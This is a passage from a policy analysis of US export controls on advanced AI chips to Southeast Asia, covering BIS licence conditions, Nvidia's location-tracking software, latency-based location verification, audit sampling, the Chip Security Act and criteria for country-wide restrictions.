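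If BIS applied the first four conditions to a Malaysian provider that wanted 100 servers, the provider would have to name its Chinese customers before the chips left the factory, and BIS could refuse the sale or ask about a particular customer. BIS would then know much more than it knew about Megaspeed, whose internal contract records do not identify the end users.

The condition on trained models addresses a problem that most other controls do not cover. A customer that trains a model in Johor can copy the weights to China and run the model on whatever chips it has there. The data centre would need to monitor large outgoing transfers to detect this, and customers with valuable trade secrets would object to the monitoring. It is also unclear how BIS would find out about a breach.

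The laboratory test would be less useful in Malaysia because it confirms a chip's capabilities before it leaves the United States, while the concern in Southeast Asia is where the chip goes and who uses it.

#### How the checks can fail

A provider may not know who its real customers are. If it rents to a reseller in Singapore that rents to a company in Hangzhou, the provider can list the company only if the reseller discloses it. The provider's list also covers "intended" users, so it can be out of date within months of delivery. Regular updates would help, and BIS could make them a condition of a licence. BIS says it will routinely confirm parts of what exporters certify, but it has very few officers overseas to do so.

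BIS probably underestimated how long the extra applications would take. It expected 100 a year and estimated that they would add 28.3 hours of work in total, or about 17 minutes each. That might be enough time to upload the documents, but collecting customer lists and security plans from a foreign data centre would take days, and the provider would do much of that work.

BIS did not extend the easier review to Chinese-owned data centres outside China. A Chinese company can therefore apply for H200s in Shenzhen and have its application judged case by case, while its subsidiary in Johor faces a presumption of denial for the same chips, even though American inspectors could visit Johor much more easily. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) makes the related criticism that the United States sent "mixed signals" about what it wanted in January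 2026, when it reopened a route for H200 sales to China while Congress was showing more interest in restricting remote access.

The November 2026 rule already requires data centres and chip exporters to conduct "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on direct and indirect Chinese ownership, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS's summary of the rule does not define "robust". The January conditions would be a sensible starting point for a definition, and a common form would save each provider from guessing what BIS wants.

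### Monitoring by Nvidia

Nvidia can check on providers without waiting for a government. It can see who is ordering and refuse to supply anyone who won't cooperate. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware, 6 November 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud companies in the region had to register with a tracking system called Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to neoclouds everywhere outside the United States.

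Fleet Intelligence is free software that Nvidia introduced in 2025. Nvidia marketed it as a way for customers to see all their chips in one place, monitor faults and check that the hardware is genuine. It also estimates where the chips are, using data that the servers send about themselves and the time messages take to travel, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that Nvidia also visits some customers after delivery to confirm that the chips are still there.

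Nvidia's location verification software monitors just over 100,000 chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone reportedly bought, so most chips in use are still outside the system. Nvidia has given no start date for the wider requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

Providers bear some of the cost, but they may also benefit. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that he worried about the new US rules "vilifying an entire region". But he said his company would gladly use Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. BIS has not announced any such benefit. If BIS promised faster decisions to providers that used the software, more of them would have a reason to install it before they had to.

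A smuggler can evade the system in several ways. One is to use a shell company that poses as a bank or a manufacturer, because the requirement applies to neoclouds. Another is to disconnect the servers. Nvidia would notice if 500 chips went offline, but it would then have to find out whether the owner had sold them, shut them down for repairs or sent them to China.

Nvidia needs outside supervision because it earns money from every sale, including sales to smugglers, and Congress is investigating whether it tried to influence the Megaspeed inquiry. For instance, BIS could require Nvidia to report chips that have sent no signal for more than 30 days, and fine the company for any it omits.

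Employees are another source of information and may know things that no software can detect. The Senate has unanimously passed a bill to reward people who tell BIS about illegal exports (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). Singapore's fraud case began with an anonymous tip-off, so there is some reason to expect results.

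### Checking where a chip is

Location verification relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted computer called a landmark server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the landmark server measures how long this took. If the round trip takes *t* and the signal moves at speed *v*, the chip can be no further away than:

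distance = v × t ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark server in Singapore sends a chip a request and gets a reply 5 milliseconds later, the chip is within 500 kilometres. Even if the owner had built a radio link that carried signals at the full speed of light, the limit would be 750 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so the chip can't be there.

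The owner of a smuggled chip can delay its response to a timed location test but can't speed it up, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot pass as one in Johor. A chip that hasn't been smuggled can still fail if its network is slow, because the test can't distinguish network delay from distance. Officials should treat a failed test as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of smuggling.

#### The limits of the method

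Voltgrid News reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the location accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell a data centre in Johor Bahru from a warehouse across town where someone is packing the servers for export. It might not even be enough to tell Johor Bahru from Singapore.

The test also depends on the key staying secret. If someone extracted the key from a chip in Shenzhen, an ordinary computer in Johor could use it to answer in the chip's place. Extracting even one key would be technically difficult, and a smuggler would have to repeat the work for every chip unless the chips shared a flaw. Some customers will also refuse to connect sensitive servers to an outside network.

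Location verification helps against chip diversion, but its most important limit is that it can't identify the user, so it doesn't help against rental. The chips that Indosat reportedly bought for a Shanghai company would have passed every check, because they were in Jakarta, where they were supposed to be.

On-site audits could cover some of the gaps, and inspectors don't need to look at every chip. Suppose a provider has 10,000 chips on its books and has secretly sold 5 per cent of them. If an inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is:

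1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 0.95

A single visit would therefore catch the provider 95 per cent of the time. The inspector has to have the servers opened and wait until the day of the visit to choose which chips to check, since a provider that knew the choice in advance could make sure those chips were there.

#### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been working on a bill to make location checks compulsory. Under the August text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), the Commerce Secretary would have a year to require a location-verification mechanism on advanced chips before anyone exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to use technology already feasible when the bill became law, so chip designers would not have to invent new hardware.

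An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), allowed the landmark-server test, periodic on-site audits, and certificates from companies headquartered in the United States that they still control their chips. The certificates would have given American cloud companies a cheaper way to comply than their foreign competitors had, much like the exemption in the five-country rule.

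House Foreign Affairs Committee members who support the Chip Security Act say it would make American chips harder to steal. The committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government about $12 million over 2026–2031, roughly the price of four GB200 racks, if Congress provided the money. The estimate excludes spending by chip designers and providers.

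In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026), a news item that the senator's office republished, reported that senators planned to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence policy bill, which Congress often finishes in December. At the start of the month, there was no public sign that the act had become law.

Nvidia has objected to a stronger measure, which would make it possible to shut down smuggled chips remotely. It argued in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). This is a serious argument against remote shutdown, but a weaker one against a system that only reports a chip's location, which Nvidia itself now requires. Foreign customers may not trust that such a system only reports location, however. A week before Nvidia's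 statement, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over alleged security risks in a chip made for the Chinese market.

### A country-wide restriction with conditions

A controlling state could also keep country-wide licensing but make it easier to predict, easier for honest companies to avoid, and easier for a cooperative government to end. The five-country rule includes parts of this design.

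| Element | Does the five-country rule have it? |
|---|---|
| A published test for adding a country | Only in outline: "higher-than-normal risk", with no measure of the risk |
| Published evidence for each country | No |
| An exemption for approved companies | Only for American-owned companies, whatever their record |
| An exemption for small orders | None announced |
| Reports on where the chips went | Yes, for exempt American companies |
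| A test for removing a country | No |
| A fixed date for review | None announced, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 |

#### Criteria for entry

A good test would measure how many chips are missing. For each country, BIS could take the number of advanced chips imported and subtract those that had been located, lawfully re-exported or scrapped. If a country imported 100,000 chips, and 92,000 had been located, 2,000 lawfully re-exported and 1,000 scrapped, 5,000 would be missing.

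BIS could then restrict a country if more than 5,000 chips were missing and the government had failed to act on specific leads within 60 days. The 5,000 figure is invented, and to apply it BIS would need much better records, which an import register, location checks and audits would provide.

Officials could reasonably object to publishing a threshold because smugglers could stay just below it. A network moving 20,000 chips could send 4,000 through each of five countries. BIS might also have intelligence it can't reveal. BIS could therefore keep the power to restrict a country immediately in an emergency, but let the restriction lapse after 180 days unless it published enough evidence to renew it. Temporary denial orders against companies already follow that timetable.

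#### Exemptions for approved firms

Approval should depend on what a company does. BIS could replace the exemption for American-owned companies with one for any provider that identifies its remote users, accepts random audits and uses location checks. Most American cloud companies would probably qualify, and NTT could too.

Small orders need a separate exemption, because a university won't go through an approval process for one server. The limit should be much lower than the Diffusion Rule's 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer. If all of Megaspeed's reported 136,000 chips had been H200s, 80 shell companies could have bought them in a year under that limit. A limit of 1 million TPP, or 63 H200s, would have required about 2,160 shell companies, while still letting the university buy seven servers.

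#### Criteria for removal

The test for leaving the list should be stricter than the test for joining it, or a country near the threshold could move on and off every year. If BIS restricted countries with more than 5,000 missing chips, it might take a country off the list once its count had stayed below 2,000 for a year and its government had kept acting on leads.

If the rule has no test for removing the licence requirement, Malaysia could build a register of chip importers and prosecute smugglers without knowing whether this would end the requirement. BIS can easily add a test, because the rule is still interim and the addition would take a few paragraphs.
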